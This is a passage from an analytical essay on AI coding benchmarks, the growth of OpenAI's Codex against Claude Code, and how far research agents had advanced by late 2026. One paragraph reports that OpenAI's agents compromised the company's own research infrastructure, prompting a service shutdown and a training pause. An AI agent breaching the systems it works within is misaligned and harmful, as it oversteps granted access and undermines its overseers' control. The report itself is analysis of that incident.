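Coding replaced mathematics exams as the main contest between the companies, and the scores became harder to trust. For 18 months the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some of its tests were flawed and that tasks had leaked into training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A broken task can fail a correct solution or pass a bad one, so a lead of a few points on such a test means little.

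Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure something closer to real work. Open-source maintainers wrote the original benchmark's criteria for whether they would accept a piece of code, and version 2.0 builds on that method with larger tasks and stricter standards. A solution earns points for each criterion it meets, but scores zero if it fails any marked as essential. These are the October 2026 results for four of the companies, alongside scores on the previous version.

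| Model | Company | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Only 7.1 points separate the four models on the older version, compared with 19.2 on the newer one, so the older test greatly understated the differences between them on large, demanding tasks. The scores are averages of points earned, so Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% is not the share of tasks it finished. Cognition also found that open-source models, especially Western ones, had a lot of room for improvement. R1 had matched o1 on a mathematics exam, but matching the leading models on this kind of work has proved harder.

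The low scores support Cognition's conclusion that agentic software engineering is "far from solved." Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin and has an interest in how people see the market, but this conclusion does not obviously help it sell Devin.

### Codex and the race with Claude Code

A coding agent runs a reasoning model in a loop with a programmer's tools. OpenAI introduced the cloud version of its agent, Codex, in May 2025. Each task starts in a separate computing environment that holds a copy of the user's code. The model reads the files, edits them and runs the tests. If a test fails, it can read the error and try again. After one to 30 minutes, it returns the changed code, along with logs and test results that the user can inspect. The first cloud version used a variant of o3 that OpenAI had adapted for software engineering.

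Software tests give the model the same kind of clear signal that reasoning models rely on in training, which helps explain why agents caught on in programming earlier than in hotel booking.

On 11 March 2026, WIRED published Zeff's feature "Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code". Citing people with direct knowledge, Zeff reported that Codex had about 5% of the usage of Anthropic's Claude Code in September 2025 and roughly 40% in January 2026. Unless Claude Code's usage fell in those months, Codex's grew at least eightfold. The percentages don't show how large either product was, and "usage" could mean people, sessions or tokens.

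Other reporting supports the premise of Zeff's feature, though not his specific ratio. Fortune put Codex at 1.6 million weekly users in early March, and Reuters reported more than 2 million by the middle of the month, with usage up fivefold since the start of the year. In April, Reuters reported that pressure from Claude Code had led OpenAI to move resources into Codex and business tools.

Zeff also reported that OpenAI hoped to use Codex for features that complete tasks across its products. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex at OpenAI, explained to Fortune (2026) that code can operate other software, so an agent that writes code can also analyse a spreadsheet or build a financial model from many documents. If that works, coding agents are a way to build the general office agents that Altman and Weil had described in 2025.

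By June the shift was nearly complete inside OpenAI, measured by tokens. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI and three universities that compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT and found that Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens of OpenAI's employees. This measure favours agents, which produce a lot of text while they work, so the figure does not mean that staff had stopped asking ChatGPT questions. OpenAI's employees are also not typical of its customers.

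### What agents could do by late 2026

The most detailed evidence on agents in AI research comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result itself, much as it once had the power to declare AGI on its own authority.

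OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research *output* per human day, but OpenAI had measured running time. An agent that works for eight hours and fails still adds a full day to the total. OpenAI also reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and it warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these measures suggest.

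Two months later OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish without any help. They appear in the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
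| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and rose even faster for the longer ones. It also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, described the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That is probably too harsh, since finishing a task after one hint from a researcher isn't much of a failure, even if it isn't an unaided success.

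These estimates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. As agents improve, people are likely to give them harder work, which would hold down the success rate and hide some of the progress. People may also learn which tasks suit an agent, which would push the rate up. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. The exact percentages therefore deserve less confidence than the direction of change, which is also supported by researchers' growing use of agents. The median researcher used them only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices.

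None of this meets the Charter's definition of AGI. An agent that needs help with more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks is not "highly autonomous", and AI research is one of the fields where agents should do best, because so much of it is code. By September OpenAI was writing more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Willison (2026) remarked that this seemed to be the company's "new AGI". An advantage of the new term is that outsiders can ask for numbers, which OpenAI had begun to provide.

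OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay alongside the September report. In it, Kahn reported, Pachocki described growing dangers, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had also acted on such concerns that summer, when it found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. The AI Now Institute's argument implies that the essay was advertising, but companies do not usually interrupt work on their main product for marketing.

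However, the loss from such restrictions can be smaller than it appears. In August, OpenAI further limited its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved most of it to other models, which made up about 85% of the loss.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics came from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities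 (November 2026) certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". The proof makes it very hard to maintain Farrell's claim that large models can only remix what people have already made, unless "remix" is stretched to include proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 150 years.
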